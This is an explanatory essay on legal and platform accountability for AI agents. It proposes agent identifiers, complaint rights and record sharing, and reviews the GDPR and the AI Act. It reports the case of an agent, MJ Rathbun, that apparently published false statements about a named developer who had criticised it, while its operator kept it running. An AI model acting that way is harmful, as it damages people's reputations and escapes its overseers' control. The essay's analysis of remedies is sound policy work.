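Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent acted on its own is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that stretch. But he doesn't have the agent's full logs, and the operator may have invented some of the story. In all three cases, the false statements about him need the same correction.

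### What an agent identifier could supply

Shambaugh calls for rules that would identify agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable. Platforms would have to enforce these rules. An agent identifier could work like a car's number plate. The agent's account would display a number that anyone could quote in a complaint, and a registrar would know which operator was responsible for the agent. The operator's name could stay private unless a court or authority needed it.

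People should also be able to use the number to find an address for complaints. The registrar could require operators to keep logs and record which model the agent was using at any given time. That record would have been useful with MJ Rathbun, since its operator kept switching models.

An identifier needs some protection against copying. When Shambaugh asked the agent's operator to come forward, he required the person to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do. A platform could run a similar check when an operator registers an agent. This would prove that the operator controls the account but would not establish their legal identity, which the registrar would have to verify separately.

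Platforms would have to enforce the system because the agents' software does not. Shambaugh notes that nobody needs to register to run OpenClaw, and that Moltbook, the platform for agents, required only an unverified X account. GitHub, where MJ Rathbun submitted its code, could refuse posts from automated accounts without an identifier. An operator could evade this by making the agent pose as a human, and anyone planning harassment probably would. Identifiers would work better with careless operators who have no particular reason to hide.

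Even a valid identifier might not have helped Shambaugh much. It would have identified an operator to contact on the first day, but this operator already knew about the criticism and left the agent running. An identifier doesn't ensure that anyone will review a complaint or provide a remedy, so the platform would also need a rule for operators who don't respond. For example, it could suspend an agent's account if nobody answers a serious complaint within 24 hours, and hide the disputed post until a person has reviewed it.

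### Late, burdensome and revealing

The most obvious weakness of a right to challenge is that people use it after the harm is done. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. A later correction will not reach all of those readers.

Operators can sometimes let people challenge a decision before it takes effect. The retailer could notify both customers of a proposed merge and wait 14 days for objections before carrying it out. That would make it harder to meet a Friday target, but few merges are too urgent to wait. The operator could also require a human to read any post about a named person before the agent publishes it. But operators can't ask permission from every stranger an agent might affect, so they must still rely mainly on prevention and containment.

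A right to challenge also makes work for people who have already been harmed. CK spent years in proceedings over a contract worth €10 a month. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he knew how such agents worked, had already removed personal information from data brokers, and could spend hours writing a reply on the same day. He expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

An operator can reduce this burden by accepting complaints in plain language, without asking for evidence, and by letting a relative or an organisation complain on someone's behalf. It should also check decisions that nobody has challenged. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, people challenge 50 and the reviewer overturns 15. If a random sample of the other decisions suggests that 2% are wrong, about 199 wrong decisions went unchallenged. An operator that relied on complaints alone would miss more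 than 90% of the errors. Kaminski and Urban are right to want an individual right in addition to general oversight.

Sharing records may expose other people's secrets. The son might want to see everything in the merged account, including his father's orders, to prove that the agent was wrong. An agent's log may also contain passwords, messages from other customers or details that would help an attacker.

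The ruling in CK's case offers a sensible way to deal with this. The operator gives the sensitive material to an independent authority, which decides what the complainant may see. The son could get his own records and a short explanation, while the authority would see both histories. This is slower than handing over the log, and the son has to trust the authority, but it is much better than letting the operator refuse every request by citing security.

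Operators may need protection too. Shambaugh found clues about the location of MJ Rathbun's operator but withheld them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. That risk is a good reason to let the public see an agent's number but not its operator's name.

### What the law covers and what is analogy

The law is clearest when, as in CK's case, an automated system assesses a person and a business relies heavily on the result. The son with his father's sofa has narrower rights. If the retailer is subject to the GDPR, he can see his personal data and have errors corrected, whether an agent or an employee made them. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, since losing an order history rarely affects anyone as much as a legal decision. That would change if the retailer automatically refused him credit because of his father's debts.

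Shambaugh's case mostly falls outside these provisions. A blog post is not obviously a decision under Article 22, and a coding agent is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running an experiment might not count. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system did not yet apply in February 2026. EU law may not have applied at all, because the operator's location is unknown. Shambaugh might have had a claim for defamation, but he would have needed a defendant.

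Applying the same requirements to agents like MJ Rathbun would therefore extend the law by analogy. The comparison is imperfect because CK had asked for a contract, whereas Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with the agent's operator. That difference strengthens the case for giving Shambaugh a way to respond, since a customer can sometimes use another company but he could not opt out of being written about.
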